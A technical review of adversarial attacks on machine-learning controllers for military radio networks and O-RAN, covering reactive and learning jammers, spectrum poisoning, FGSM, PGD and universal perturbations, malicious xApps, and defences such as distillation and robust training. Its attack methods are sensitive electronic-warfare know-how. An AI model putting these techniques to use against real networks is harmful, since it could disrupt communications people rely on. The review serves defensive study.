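# Adversarial robustness of distributed machine learning for tactical network control and spectrum allocation

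## How learned controllers run a radio network, and where an adversary can reach them

A tactical network is a military radio network with moving nodes, intermittent links, little bandwidth, and little or no fixed infrastructure. Running one means repeatedly deciding which frequency channel each radio uses, how much power it transmits at, which modulation turns its bits into a signal, which neighbour it sends a message to next, and how the users split the bandwidth. Planners have traditionally settled much of this before a mission. For the past several years, researchers have tried to use machine learning instead. A learned controller is a trained model that sets a radio's or a network's channel, power, route or bandwidth shares from what the radios measure during operation.

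Adversarial robustness is how well such a controller keeps working when someone is trying to make it fail. An adversary can jam a channel, transmit false signals, tamper with the results the controller learns from, or take over some of the radios that train together. Most published experiments simulate civilian or generic networks, so the mechanisms they describe apply to military radios more reliably than the numbers they report.

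### What a jammer does to a link, and to a fixed plan

The amount of data a link can carry depends on its signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio (SINR), which is the power of the wanted signal at the receiver divided by the power of everything else arriving there:

SINR = h_TR · P_T / (I + h_JR · P_J + σ²)

Here P_T is the transmitter's power and h_TR the share of it that survives the trip to the receiver. P_J and h_JR are the same two quantities for the jammer, I is interference from friendly radios on the same channel, and σ² is background noise. The best achievable rate, in bits per second for each hertz of bandwidth, is then

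rate = log2(1 + SINR)

Real radios get less than this, but the formula shows the main conflict of interest in a shared network. A radio that turns up its power raises its own numerator, but also the denominator of every neighbour on its channel. It also becomes easier for a jammer to detect.

Jammers differ mainly in when they transmit. A constant jammer transmits all the time, a random jammer alternates between transmitting and sleeping to save energy, and a sweeping jammer steps through the channels in a preset order. A deceptive jammer sends well-formed traffic instead of noise, so other radios register the channel as in ordinary use. *Learning Self-Awareness Models for Physical Layer Security in Cognitive and AI-enabled Radios* (2022) classes constant, random and deceptive jammers as proactive because they transmit whether or not there is anything to disrupt. A reactive jammer listens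 first and jams only the transmissions it detects. This saves energy and makes the jammer harder to find, but *A Survey on Wireless Security* (2015) points out that the jammer does nothing if the signal reaching it is too faint to sense. *Jamming Attacks and Anti-Jamming Strategies in Wireless Networks* (2021) describes an energy-efficient reactive jammer for Wi-Fi that researchers built from ordinary smartphones. A learning jammer trains its own model to predict or degrade the controller's choices.

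A radio can counter the simpler kinds of jammer by detecting their pattern and changing band or power, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Deceiving Reactive Jammers in Wireless Networks* (2021). A radio following a plan fixed before the mission cannot adapt this way. According to *From single-band fragility to adaptive spectrum control* (2026), a trade-press article in Military Embedded Systems rather than a measurement study, when a single-band radio's operating channel degrades, its performance drops sharply, it has few ways to recover, and the systems that depend on the link also lose coordination.

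In *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning*, Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2025) simulate one transmitter, one receiver and one reactive jammer. The noise is 0.1, the transmitter's maximum power is 1 and the jammer's power is 100. At full power with no jamming, the SINR is 10 and the rate is 3.46. With the jammer active next to the receiver, the SINR falls to about 0.01 and the rate to 0.014. The jammer transmits only when the power it senses passes a threshold, which is 0.2 after a slot in which it stayed silent and 0.4 after a slot in which it jammed. If half the transmitter's power reaches a jammer that has been silent, the transmitter can use a power of just under 0.4, which the jammer senses as just under 0.2, and get a rate of about 2.3 without triggering it.

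The learned controller found this kind of quiet setting without knowing the thresholds. Its reward averaged about 1.83 per slot over the 20,000 training episodes, against 0.02 for a radio fixed at full power. This comparison overstates the benefit of learning, because full power is a poor fixed setting against this jammer. A radio fixed at 0.19 would have stayed under the threshold in both of the jammer's positions and earned about 1.54 by the same formula. Most of the gap therefore comes from staying under the threshold, and the rest comes from readjusting when the jammer moves. When Sagduyu and colleagues added a second channel and a choice of modulation, and let the fixed radio change channel periodically, the learned controller's total reward was about twice the baseline's (43,737 against 22,195). A US Army small-business contract supported the work, but the simulation has two radios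 and a jammer in free space, with no terrain and no other users.

### The control loop

In each time slot, every learned controller in this field runs some version of the same loop. The controller receives an observation, which is the information the radio has measured or received about the network. Its policy, the rule that maps observations to actions, then picks a channel, a power level or a next hop. The network responds, and the controller receives a reward, such as the rate achieved. An update then shifts the policy towards actions that earned high rewards. Choosing channels slot by slot from what the radio has sensed, rather than by a fixed plan, is called dynamic spectrum access.

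A simulation in *Adversarial Jamming Attacks and Defense Strategies via Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) serves as a small example for the rest of the subject. A radio faces 16 channels, two of which are good in any time slot. The good pair moves through the channels in a fixed cycle, advancing with probability 0.95 in each slot and otherwise staying put. The radio is not given this cycle. In each slot it picks one channel and receives +1 if that channel was good or −1 if it was bad, but gets no information about the others. It records the result as a row of 16 numbers, with zeros for the fifteen channels it didn't pick, and uses the latest 16 rows as its observation.

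The trained controller from *A Deep Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Framework for Dynamic Multichannel Access* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2019) picks a good channel about 95% of the time, compared with one time in eight for random choice. This leaves little room for improvement, because if successive pairs share no channel, even a radio programmed with the exact cycle would miss the one slot in twenty when the pair fails to advance.

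This problem can be modelled as a Markov decision process. When the world is in state s and the controller takes action a, the world moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a) and the controller receives a reward r. The controller tries to maximise the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the controller receives an observation o, with probability O(o | s′, a), instead of the state itself. In the example, the state is the condition of all 16 channels and the observation is the condition of one, so the radio needs its 16 rows of memory.

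Whether the state includes the jammer matters a good deal. In the two-radio simulation above, the jammer changes its threshold according to what it last sensed, so the transmitter's current choice affects the jamming it meets next. Sagduyu and colleagues criticize most earlier studies for assuming that the jammer does not respond to the transmitter. They argue that a controller trained on that assumption learns only one-step rewards and fails once the jammer adapts. The argument is mathematically sound, but their experiments compare the learned controller only with fixed settings, so they do not show how large the failure is.

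Three families of algorithm do most of the learning. Q-learning keeps a table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the total discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After every slot it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The bracketed term is the new estimate (the reward just received plus the best value available from the new state) minus the old one. The learning rate α sets how far the table entry moves toward the new estimate. In the simulation with one channel and adjustable power, the table has two rows, one for when the last transmission was jammed and one for when it was not, and 101 columns, one for each power level. The radio usually takes the action with the highest value, but with a small probability ε it tries a random one so that it can discover better actions.

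A table will not do for the 16-channel radio. Each remembered row can take 32 forms (16 channels, good or bad), so 16 rows can take 32¹⁶, or about 10²⁴. A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network Q(s, a; θ), where θ stands for the network's weights. The radio stores past slots in a buffer, draws B of them at random, and adjusts θ to shrink the mean squared surprise:

L(θ) = (1/B) Σ [ y − Q(s, a; θ) ]², with y = r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′; θ⁻)

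θ⁻ is an older copy of the weights, which the algorithm refreshes occasionally so that the target does not shift at every step. When Sagduyu and colleagues replaced the table with a deep Q-network, and the clean jammed-or-not signal with raw received power, the total reward fell by 3% with one channel and by 10% with two. Because they made both changes together, we can't tell how much of the drop came from the network and how much from the less clear observation.

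Actor-critic methods, which the 16-channel radio uses, split the work between two networks. The actor π_θ(a | o) gives each action a probability. The critic V(o) estimates how much reward to expect from the present observation onwards. After each slot the algorithm computes the critic's error,

δ = r + γV(o′) − V(o)

and trains the critic to make δ² small. The actor moves by θ ← θ + α δ ∇ log π_θ(a | o), which makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic expected and less likely if it turned out worse. *Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Multichannel Access* (2018) reports that such a controller was competitive with a deep Q-network on 16 channels and beat it on 32 and 64.

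Routing and bandwidth allocation use the same loop with different quantities. *Applications of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Communication in Network Management* (Pi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveys routing schemes in which each router is a separate learner that observes its own queue and its neighbours' queues, chooses the next hop for a packet, and aims to keep the average transmission time low.

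### Where the training happens

When a network has more than one radio, its designers must decide whose experience each radio learns from. That choice determines which messages the radios send over the air, and therefore what an adversary can attack.

Many designs train controllers centrally and then let each radio act on its own. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Channel Access and Power Control* (Wang, Gursoy and Velipasalar, 2021), a central unit trains one deep Q-network on information from all the users, then sends a copy to each transmitter, which from then on decides alone. *Coordinated Anti-Jamming Resilience in Swarm Networks via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Abolhassani, Erpek and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach for a swarm of ten transmitter–receiver pairs. During training, a central network receives the total transmit power on each channel and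 the jammer's own state. In operation, each radio has only the power its receiver senses on each channel, its last action and its last reward. A simulator can supply the jammer's state, but anyone training in the field would have to estimate it, or else train in a simulator and hope that the real jammer behaves the same way. Pi and colleagues add that a change in the network's layout may force every radio to retrain, which is a serious problem for a tactical network because its layout changes all the time.

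In fully independent learning, each radio trains its own model on its own experience, so there is no central unit to lose and there are no training messages to intercept. But because all the radios are learning at once, each one's environment keeps changing for reasons it cannot observe. For example, a channel that a radio learned was quiet may now be busy because three neighbours learned the same thing. Training a separate model for every radio also takes more computation.

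Federated learning falls between these. Each radio trains on its own data and shares only its model update. A server or the radios themselves then combine the updates, in the simplest case by averaging them. The closest example in the survey by Pi and colleagues is a packet-routing scheme in which neighbours send each other copies of their neural networks. Given enough memory of past packets, it lost fewer packets and delivered them faster than a version in which neighbours exchanged only delay estimates, but it needed 512 bytes per message instead of 8. That 64-fold difference matters on a crowded tactical channel, though it would be negligible on a wired network. Another scheme in the survey reduces traffic by having drones exchange their 1,024-byte Q-tables only when they detect jamming, but this means the drones send their largest messages when messages are least likely to get through.

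Real designs mix the categories. Abolhassani and colleagues allow for radios that upload summaries of their experience during deployment and receive updated weights in return. This helps the swarm adapt to a changing jammer, but it also lets an adversary who can alter the uploads influence training.

### Jamming, deception and four points of attack

Military usage distinguishes denying a channel from misleading its users. The US Army manual *FM 24-33* defines jamming as deliberate radiation meant to impair the enemy's use of electronic equipment, and uses the term "intrusion" for putting energy into a transmission path to deceive operators or cause confusion. IEEE's *Electronic Warfare* similarly distinguishes flooding a band with interference from transmitting false signals that mislead. A jammed radio loses the slot, whereas deception gives a controller a wrong estimate of the network's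 state, which can spoil many slots after the signal has stopped.

Jamming a learned controller can both deny it a channel and corrupt its observations. If a jammer hits a good channel just as the 16-channel radio picks it, the radio loses the slot. If the radio cannot tell jamming from a bad channel, it also records −1, which is false information about the cycle it is trying to follow. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) rightly calls the connection between jamming and attacking observations straightforward. Jamming can also influence which network a unit uses. Military Embedded Systems' *Resilient tactical communications for air and missile defense in contested environments* (2026) describes adversaries who jam tactical voice and data networks, often forcing units onto less secure alternatives.

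An adversary's options depend on knowledge as well as power. An adversary with white-box knowledge has the model's structure and weights, and can use them to calculate the input change that does the most damage. With black-box knowledge, it can only watch what the controller does. Wang and colleagues consider the weights out of reach for an outside jammer, which is reasonable for a model sealed inside a radio. But armies lose radios, and if a central unit has given every radio the same copy of the model, one captured radio may reveal the whole network's policy.

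An adversary can attack the loop first at its inputs. In an evasion attack, the adversary changes what a trained model receives so that it decides wrongly. The adversary must know roughly what the radio measures and how it tends to respond, and must get a signal to the victim's receiver at the right time and strength, through fading it does not control. The difficulty depends on what the radio observes. The 16-channel radio listens to one channel per slot, so it misses a false signal on any of the other fifteen. The swarm radios measure power on every channel, which gives them more information but also allows a transmission anywhere in the band to change their input.

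The second point where an adversary can reach the controller is its feedback, which matters most while the controller is still learning. Corrupting feedback is one form of poisoning, the corruption of the data, rewards or model updates from which a model learns. The adversary needs to know which signal serves as the reward (often an acknowledgement or a rate report) and must be able to block it, forge it, or jam chosen slots so that good actions look bad. Under the update rule with a learning rate of 0.1, a single −1 in place of a +1 leaves the entry 0.2 lower than it should be, and the entry stays low until correct rewards raise it again. Freezing the weights after training stops false rewards from changing them, but a forged reward can still affect the 16-channel radio and the swarm radios because both take past rewards as part of their next observation.

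The third weakness is that a good policy is often predictable. Without altering anything beforehand, an adversary can observe the controller, train its own model of the controller's behaviour, and jam the channel it expects the controller to use next. A reactive jammer must detect the transmission and respond before the slot ends, whereas a predicting jammer can choose its channel at the same moment as its victim. The learning jammer that Wang and colleagues built had no access to the victim's weights and could listen to only one channel per slot, yet it held the 16-channel controller to 20% accuracy or less for about 80% of the time. It needed to observe the victim for a long time after the victim's behaviour had settled. It also needed to know, after each slot, whether it had picked the same channel as the victim and whether the victim's transmission had succeeded, which the simulation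 told it. The jammer in the 2021 study similarly overhears the victims' rate reports. Encryption on a military link should make such reports harder to read, but it does not hide that a radio transmitted or on which channel, and a patient listener can use that information.

Finally, an adversary can attack the messages between radios, which carry observations, rewards, Q-values or whole models, depending on the design. An outsider can jam these messages, or forge them if the network does not authenticate its traffic. A captured or compromised radio is worse, because it knows the protocol and holds valid keys, so its false messages are properly signed. Computer scientists call a participant that may send arbitrary false reports or updates Byzantine. A Byzantine radio needs very little transmitter power and no knowledge of other radios' channels. The communication constraints that Pi and colleagues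 catalogue are limited bandwidth and noise, but a scheme that tolerates noise may not tolerate false updates. Noise tends to average out over many messages, while false updates can all shift the model in the same direction. If the network takes a plain average of updates from ten radios, one that exaggerates its update tenfold moves the shared model by the full amount it wants. Designers therefore use robust aggregation rules, such as taking a median, to limit the influence of any single sender.

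## False signals and altered data at the controller's input

A simple example of evasion involves a radio that senses the power on two channels and transmits on the quieter one. Channel A is at −80 dBm and channel B is at −78 dBm (decibels relative to one milliwatt, where more negative means quieter), so the radio should pick A. If an adversary raises the reading for A by 1.5 dB and lowers the reading for B by 1.5 dB, the radio receives −78.5 dBm for A and −79.5 dBm for B, and picks B.

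That mistake does little harm, because the radio accepts only 2 dB more interference than it had to. If a radio simply picks the channel with the lowest noise reading, and no reading is wrong by more than e dB, the chosen channel is at most 2e dB noisier than the best one. A neural network has no such guarantee. A small change in its input can flip its output, and the output may be a drastic step such as switching off a cell at the busiest hour.

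Which errors an adversary can cause depends on how it reaches the input. A transmitter can add power to a channel but can't normally remove any, so an adversary working over the air would have to reverse the choice by raising A by more than 2 dB while leaving B alone. The false signal would have to arrive at more than about −82.3 dBm, the level that would make A equal to B. A program that can write to the network's database can raise or lower either number.

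### Computing the change

With two channels, the adversary can see which way to push each reading. A neural network may have thousands of inputs, so the adversary uses the gradient, which gives the effect of each input on the model's error. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the true input, y the correct decision and θ the model's weights. J is the loss, which is large when the model's decision is wrong. The sign function keeps only the direction of each input's effect on the loss, so every input moves up or down by the same amount ε. In the two-channel case, let J be the reading for A minus the reading for B. The gradient is then +1 for A and −1 for B. With ε = 1.5 dB, the formula gives the two errors described above.

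If the loss is roughly linear, with weight wᵢ on input i, shifting every input by ε in the direction that increases the loss raises it by about ε Σ|wᵢ|. This sum grows with the number of inputs, so in an image of 128 by 128 pixels the adversary can make 16,384 small changes that each add to the loss.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller size α:

xₜ₊₁ = Proj[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y)) ]

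Proj pulls each input back to within ε of its original value. PGD usually finds a more damaging change than FGSM because it recomputes the gradient after every step, but it takes longer. To force one particular decision, the adversary replaces y with that decision and subtracts the gradient term instead of adding it.

Both methods require the weights θ or a good substitute for them. They also assume that the adversary can set every input separately. Someone editing a database could realistically do this, but it is much harder for someone transmitting from a distance.

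### False signals during sensing

An adversary can produce some false signals without computing gradients. In many dynamic spectrum access schemes, a band has a primary user with priority, and other radios must stay off the band while that user transmits. In primary-user emulation, an adversary imitates the primary user's signal so that the other radios give up usable channels. The imitation must be convincing, but the adversary does not need to know anything about the controller's model. A military network is exposed to this attack if it shares a band with civilian or allied users and yields to them.

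*Adversarial Deep Learning for Over-the-Air Spectrum Poisoning Attacks* (Sagduyu, Shi and Erpek, 2019) simulates an adversary that learns when a false signal will do the most harm. A transmitter shares one channel with a background user whose traffic comes in bursts. Each time slot has a short sensing period, then a data period, then an acknowledgement if the data arrived. The transmitter feeds its last ten power readings to a neural network that labels the slot busy or idle, and it transmits only in slots labelled idle. With no adversary, it delivered data in 95 of the 96 idle slots in a 500-slot test, which the paper counts as a throughput of 98.96%.

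The adversary first works out the slot length from the gaps between acknowledgements, which it can detect without decoding. It then trains its own neural network to predict from its power readings which slots will end in an acknowledgement. These readings differ from the transmitter's because the adversary is in a different place, but after training on 500 slots, the network missed only 4 of 95 successful transmissions and raised 8 false alarms in the other 405 slots.

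In the test-time attack, the adversary transmits during the sensing period of each slot in which it expects a transmission to succeed. The transmitter mistakes this signal for the background user's and stays silent. It transmitted in only 4 of 500 slots and succeeded in 3, for a throughput of 3.13%. The earlier *Spectrum Data Poisoning with Adversarial Deep Learning* (2019) reports the same result and calls for new defences. The attack did not need a strong signal: under the simulation's inverse-square path loss, the false signal reached the transmitter at about five times the noise level, half the strength of the real background user's.

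The attack also saved energy. Sagduyu and colleagues assume that sensing takes 10% of a slot and data 90%, so sending false signals during sensing takes a ninth of the transmission time needed to jam the data. A conventional jammer with enough energy to jam one slot in nine reduced throughput only to 41.67%. This comparison favors the jammer, because the same energy would be enough to send false signals in all 500 sensing periods, and the adversary, at its prediction rates, needed to send them in only about a hundred.

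Timing may be the hardest part in practice. The adversary's network uses the current power reading as one of its inputs, so the adversary must sense, decide and transmit before the sensing period ends. The transmitter's network took 0.31 milliseconds to make one decision on a small graphics processor, and the adversary's takes about as long. In a one-millisecond slot, the 0.1-millisecond sensing period would end before the adversary had decided. The attack would need longer slots, faster hardware, or a predictor that relied only on earlier slots.

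If the transmitter retrains periodically, the adversary can send the same false signals while the transmitter collects new training data. The data then include idle slots in which the transmitter sensed high power, so it probably learns that power is a poor sign of a busy channel. After retraining, it transmitted in 158 of 500 slots, up from 98. Throughput fell only to 87.27%, but the share of transmissions that succeeded fell from 96.94% to 60.76%. On a battlefield, the failed transmissions could matter more than the lost throughput, because each one drains the battery and gives an enemy another chance to locate the radio.

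Combining this with the test-time attack lowers throughput to 2.72%. This figure and the 3.13% both represent three successful transmissions, and they differ only because the later test had 110 idle slots instead of 96. For poisoned retraining followed by ordinary jamming, the paper gives 37.27% in its table of results and 5.45% in its text. The table is probably right, since 37.27% is the throughput that remains if the jammer removes 55 of 96 successes.

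As a defence, the transmitter can do the opposite of what its neural network recommends in some slots, so that the adversary trains on misleading acknowledgements. It picks the slots in which the network is most confident, because reversing those decisions misleads the adversary most. With 20% of decisions reversed, throughput under the test-time attack recovered to 41.67%, and with 60% it reached 76.04%. At 80%, throughput fell to 56.25% because the transmitter's choices had become too unreliable.

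These figures make the defence look better than it is. At the 60% setting only 18.07% of transmissions succeeded, so the transmitter must have transmitted in about 404 of the 500 slots, mostly colliding with the background user. A radio with no sensor that transmitted in every slot would have done better on both measures, using about 99% of the idle slots with a success rate of 19%. Because the adversary in this test never jams data, the only drawback of ignoring the sensor is more interference with the background user, which sensing was meant to prevent. Sagduyu and colleagues also propose a version in which the receiver withholds real acknowledgements and sends false ones. This should confuse the adversary without the extra interference, but they give no separate results for it.

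The adversary needs only a receiver that can identify acknowledgements and a transmitter within range, both of which a battlefield adversary could well have. The attack does not require model weights, a password or a place in the network. Encryption would not help much, since the adversary never reads the acknowledgements. Frequency hopping and irregular slot timing would make the acknowledgements harder to find, but the simulation uses one channel, regular slot timing and radios that do not move during the attack.

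### Altering data inside the network software

An adversary can alter a controller's input without transmitting a radio signal if the network shares measurements among programs from different suppliers, as in O-RAN, an open architecture for cellular networks. The base station reports measurements to a near-real-time controller, whose control cycles take 10 milliseconds to 1 second. Control programs called xApps run on this controller, read the measurements from a shared database, and send back decisions. A slower controller runs similar programs, called rApps, on cycles longer than a second. A malicious xApp with permission to write to the database can alter a measurement before another xApp reads it.

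*Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN* (Sapavath, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tests such attacks on an xApp that identifies the type of interference from an image of the received signal. The base station lowers its modulation if the interference sweeps across frequencies, changes channel if it is a steady tone, and does nothing if there is none, so a wrong label triggers the wrong response. The classifier was 99.9% accurate on simulated 5G signals. PGD with ε = 0.04 reduced its accuracy to zero, and stronger FGSM attacks reduced it to chance. The attacks also reduced network capacity, but this result is simulated because, although the xApp ran on a laboratory framework, the 5G network ran in MATLAB.

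A year later, *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN* (Chiejina, Kim and colleagues, 2024) repeated the attack with a real base station, user device and jammer, all built from software-defined radios. The xApp decides whether a jammer is interfering with the user's signal. If so, the base station adapts its modulation and coding to link conditions; otherwise, it uses the fastest setting. One version reads spectrograms, which are images of signal power by time and frequency. The other reads four performance metrics: SINR, data rate, modulation and coding setting, and the share of data blocks that arrive with errors.

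The two versions were 98% and 97.9% accurate before the attack. With ε = 0.1, accuracy fell to 0% on spectrograms and 3.7% on metrics, and the network's throughput fell too. Guessing between two labels would score about 50%, so the attack was steering the model to the wrong label. Chiejina and colleagues suggest that spectrograms were easier to attack because they contain far more numbers, which fits the sum given earlier. On the live network, FGSM did slightly more damage than five-step PGD, probably because it altered the newest data sooner.

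Their defence was distillation. They trained a teacher network whose final scores zᵢ they divided by a temperature T before turning them into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A high T spreads the probability more evenly over the possible answers. A second network of the same size was then trained to match these softer probabilities as well as the correct labels, which should make it less sensitive to small changes in its input. Under attack, it was 96% accurate on spectrograms and 98.3% on metrics.

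Both experiments assume a white-box adversary with access to the database. Chiejina and colleagues call this assumption highly practical because O-RAN is open. This overstates how practical it is, because O-RAN publishes its interfaces but not the weights inside each supplier's xApp.

The attacks described so far target classifiers whose labels trigger a fixed response. In *Implementing and Evaluating Security in O-RAN*, Groen, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) tested a controller trained by reinforcement learning, which picks a scheduling rule for each of three classes of traffic and divides 50 blocks of bandwidth among them. They changed more than 95% of its actions by adding random noise to the performance metrics it receives. They used no gradients or knowledge of the model.

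They then passed the metrics through an autoencoder, a network that discards unusual variation by compressing its input. Their figures imply that the scheduling rule still changed about 70% of the time and the bandwidth shares about 30%. The average distance from the intended action also roughly halved for scheduling and shrank more than 13-fold for bandwidth. These results are evidence that a learned controller's actions can change easily even without a clever adversary. But a different action is not always worse, and Groen and colleagues do not report how the changes affected users' throughput or delay.

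### Attacking a copy of the victim

*Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) does not assume that the adversary has the victim model's weights. The adversary's malicious program reads the shared data, observes the victim's decisions, and writes altered data back.

O-RAN's security rules should make that combination hard to obtain. An xApp needs a certificate signed by the operator, the controller checks its software package for tampering, and access policies limit each xApp to the data its role requires. Gajjar and colleagues describe several ways round these controls. An adversary could compromise a supplier and hide code that stays dormant until after installation, and most controllers do not monitor what an xApp does once it is running. An operator could also give an xApp write access when it only needs to read. These openings are plausible,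 but the experiments begin with the malicious program already inside the controller, so they measure the damage it can do but not how likely it is to get in.

Once inside, the adversary trains a surrogate model of the victim's decisions. In the spectrogram test, it recorded 3,000 spectrograms with the victim's classifications and trained several types of neural network on them. It then used a surrogate's gradients to compute changes, which it applied to the victim's data. Changes that make one model misclassify data often transfer to another because models that have learned the same task tend to separate "jammed" from "clear" in similar places.

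The adversary must also be fast. Even with FGSM, computing a change for one spectrogram took 1.4 seconds with a MobileNet surrogate and 4 seconds with a larger DenseNet surrogate. The near-real-time controller needs its answer within a second, so the victim would receive 64.5% of spectrograms unaltered with MobileNet and 87.5% with DenseNet.

Gajjar and colleagues get round this with a universal perturbation, a single pattern u that the adversary computes in advance and adds to every input. The pattern must satisfy two conditions:

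‖u‖ ≤ ε and Pr[ C(x + u) ≠ C(x) ] ≥ 1 − ζ

C(x) is the model's decision on input x, and ζ is the share of inputs on which the pattern u may fail. The algorithm goes through the recorded inputs one at a time. When u does not yet change the decision on an input, the algorithm finds the smallest addition that would, adds it to u, and shrinks u back to the size limit if necessary. It stops when u fails on no more than a share ζ of the inputs.

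The victim's accuracy on spectrograms fell as the adversary's budget ε grew:

| Change to the input | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, surrogate with the victim's own design | 54.8% | 22.0% | 5.8% | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| FGSM, DenseNet surrogate | 91.8% | 87.2% | 66.2% | 39.8% | 22.1% |
| Universal, DenseNet surrogate | 99.4% | 98.8% | 89.2% | 74.5% | 37.3% |
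| Universal, MobileNet surrogate | 99.3% | 96.9% | 92.7% | 84.7% | 59.8% |

The top row shows how much knowing the victim's design helps the attacker. Without that knowledge, small changes had little effect, and the universal patterns had almost none at ε = 0.1, the budget that had sufficed for the 2024 white-box attack. The DenseNet pattern brought accuracy below 50% only at ε = 0.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the reported distances suggest, that budget is large, since it lets the adversary move a pixel by half its full range.

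However, the universal patterns changed the data by less than their budget allowed. Across the four surrogates whose design differed from the victim's, patterns with ε = 0.5 changed the data by 0.152 on average, while FGSM with ε = 0.2 changed it by 0.194. The patterns still cut accuracy by 3.9 percentage points more than FGSM did.

A surrogate's agreement with the victim on ordinary data was a poor guide to how well its attacks would transfer. A ResNet surrogate gave the same answer as the victim 98.8% of the time, and a crude single-layer network did so only 62.3% of the time. Yet at ε = 0.5, the single-layer network's pattern reduced the victim's accuracy to 72.0%, while ResNet's reduced it only to 76.4%. A defender therefore can't assume that an attack will fail just because the adversary's copy of the model is poor.

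The performance-metric test used 2,910 records, half with interference and half without. The surrogate was trained on 1,455 of them and matched the victim model's output 97.7% of the time. A universal pattern again succeeded with a smaller average change than FGSM needed. Altered metrics should be easier to detect than altered images because the metrics constrain one another. For example, if the SINR drops while the modulation stays the same, the error rate should not improve. The experiment did not check for such inconsistencies.

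On the live network, Gajjar and colleagues used the MobileNet pattern. The xApp failed to detect the jammer properly, so the base station kept a fixed modulation instead of adapting. More data blocks arrived with errors, and throughput fell. FGSM changes computed for each spectrogram did less harm because they often came too late. Gajjar and colleagues report the results as distributions and give no average loss. Readers can't work it out from the accuracy table either, because accuracy combines false alarms with missed jammers, and only a missed jammer leaves the base station on the wrong setting.

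An adversary has more time to attack the slower controller, and its decisions are more consequential. Gajjar and colleagues targeted a power-saving rApp that uses each cell's load to choose among six actions, which switch one or both of a site's extra-capacity cells on or off. They computed a universal pattern that pushed the model towards one chosen action. With ε = 0.5 and a MobileNet surrogate, the pattern produced that action 68.8% of the time and a wrong action of any kind 90.0% of the time.

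In an emulated network with three coverage cells and six capacity cells, the adversary switched off two capacity cells at peak load. Their users moved to the overlapping coverage cell, which could not serve everyone as well, and throughput dropped suddenly. PGD produced the adversary's chosen action more often than the universal pattern did, but it took almost half an hour to process 500 inputs, whereas a precomputed universal pattern can be applied immediately.

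### What stops these attacks

Gajjar and colleagues tried distillation and training on perturbed inputs as defences, and counted an attack as successful if it pushed accuracy below 50%. On spectrograms, distillation increased the average change the adversary needed by only 0.05. Training on 10,500 perturbed spectrograms alongside the 1,500 originals increased it by 0.16, to 0.35, nearly doubling it. However, the perturbed spectrograms came from the same type of surrogate that the adversary used, which favours the defender.

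This result may differ from the near-complete recovery that Chiejina and colleagues reported for distillation because their test stopped at ε = 0.1, while the later one allowed much larger changes. The later adversary also took its gradients from a surrogate model, and distilling the victim model does not flatten the surrogate's gradients. Distillation looks useful against small changes but weak against larger ones.

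Encryption addresses a different threat, an adversary that alters reports between the base station and the controller. Groen and colleagues found that encryption added at most 50 microseconds of processing delay and at least 57 bytes to each packet. On Chiejina and colleagues' testbed, a report of four metrics takes 20 bytes, so the encryption overhead would be nearly three times the size of the data. A cable would easily carry the extra bytes, but they could matter on a crowded tactical radio link. Encryption also does not protect against a malicious xApp, which reads and writes the data after the controller has decrypted it.

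The more direct remedy is to let only the service that receives the base station's reports change them, and to give xApps read-only access. None of the database attacks described here could then start. Gajjar and colleagues also recommend auditing permissions regularly, monitoring xApps after installation, and checking the shared data for anomalies, though they tested none of these. An adversary can still exploit read access. They cite an experiment in which an authorised subscriber to a network's analytics passed the analytics to a jammer, which could then have an effect similar to constant jamming while using much less energy.

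A battlefield adversary would need insider access to alter the shared data. A state could get that access by compromising a software supplier, and Gajjar and colleagues give a state-linked entity as their example of a motivated attacker. This is a concern for a military unit that runs its own 5G network on O-RAN software. A group of handheld radios with no central controller has no shared database to alter, so an adversary would have to reach the radios' inputs over the air or capture a radio.

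## Training a controller for the worst observation it may receive

Access rules that can keep a malicious program out of a shared database don't stop a receiver from picking up a false signal. Encryption and secure hardware don't help either, as Balakrishnan, Arvinte and colleagues point out in *Enhancing O-RAN Security* (2024), because the reading is already wrong when the radio takes it. A designer can instead train the controller so that a wrong reading does little harm.

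Training a controller for the worst observation it may receive is harder than training a classifier on perturbed images. An image has a correct label, but nobody knows the best channel in advance, and each choice affects the conditions the radio faces next.

### A decision process with false observations

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2020) defines a state-adversarial Markov decision process, which adds an adversary to the ordinary Markov decision process. When the network is in state s, the adversary shows the controller an observation o from a set B(s) of allowed observations. The controller chooses its action from o, but the reward and the next state depend on the true state s. For example, a clear channel is still clear when a false signal makes it look busy to the controller.

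In a POMDP, observation errors follow fixed probabilities, whereas here the adversary picks whichever error does the most damage to the policy in use. This model also differs from a robust Markov decision process, in which the controller observes the true state but the transition probabilities may change. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns that researchers use the term "robust reinforcement learning" for both. A radio can face both problems, because a false signal during sensing changes only the observation, while jamming during the data period changes what the network delivers.

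The robust objective is

max_π min_ν E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ], with ν(s) ∈ B(s)

where ν is the adversary's rule for choosing a false observation in each state. For a fixed policy π, the worst-case Bellman operator evaluates the inner minimum:

(T V)(s) = min_{o ∈ B(s)} Σₐ π(a | o) Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

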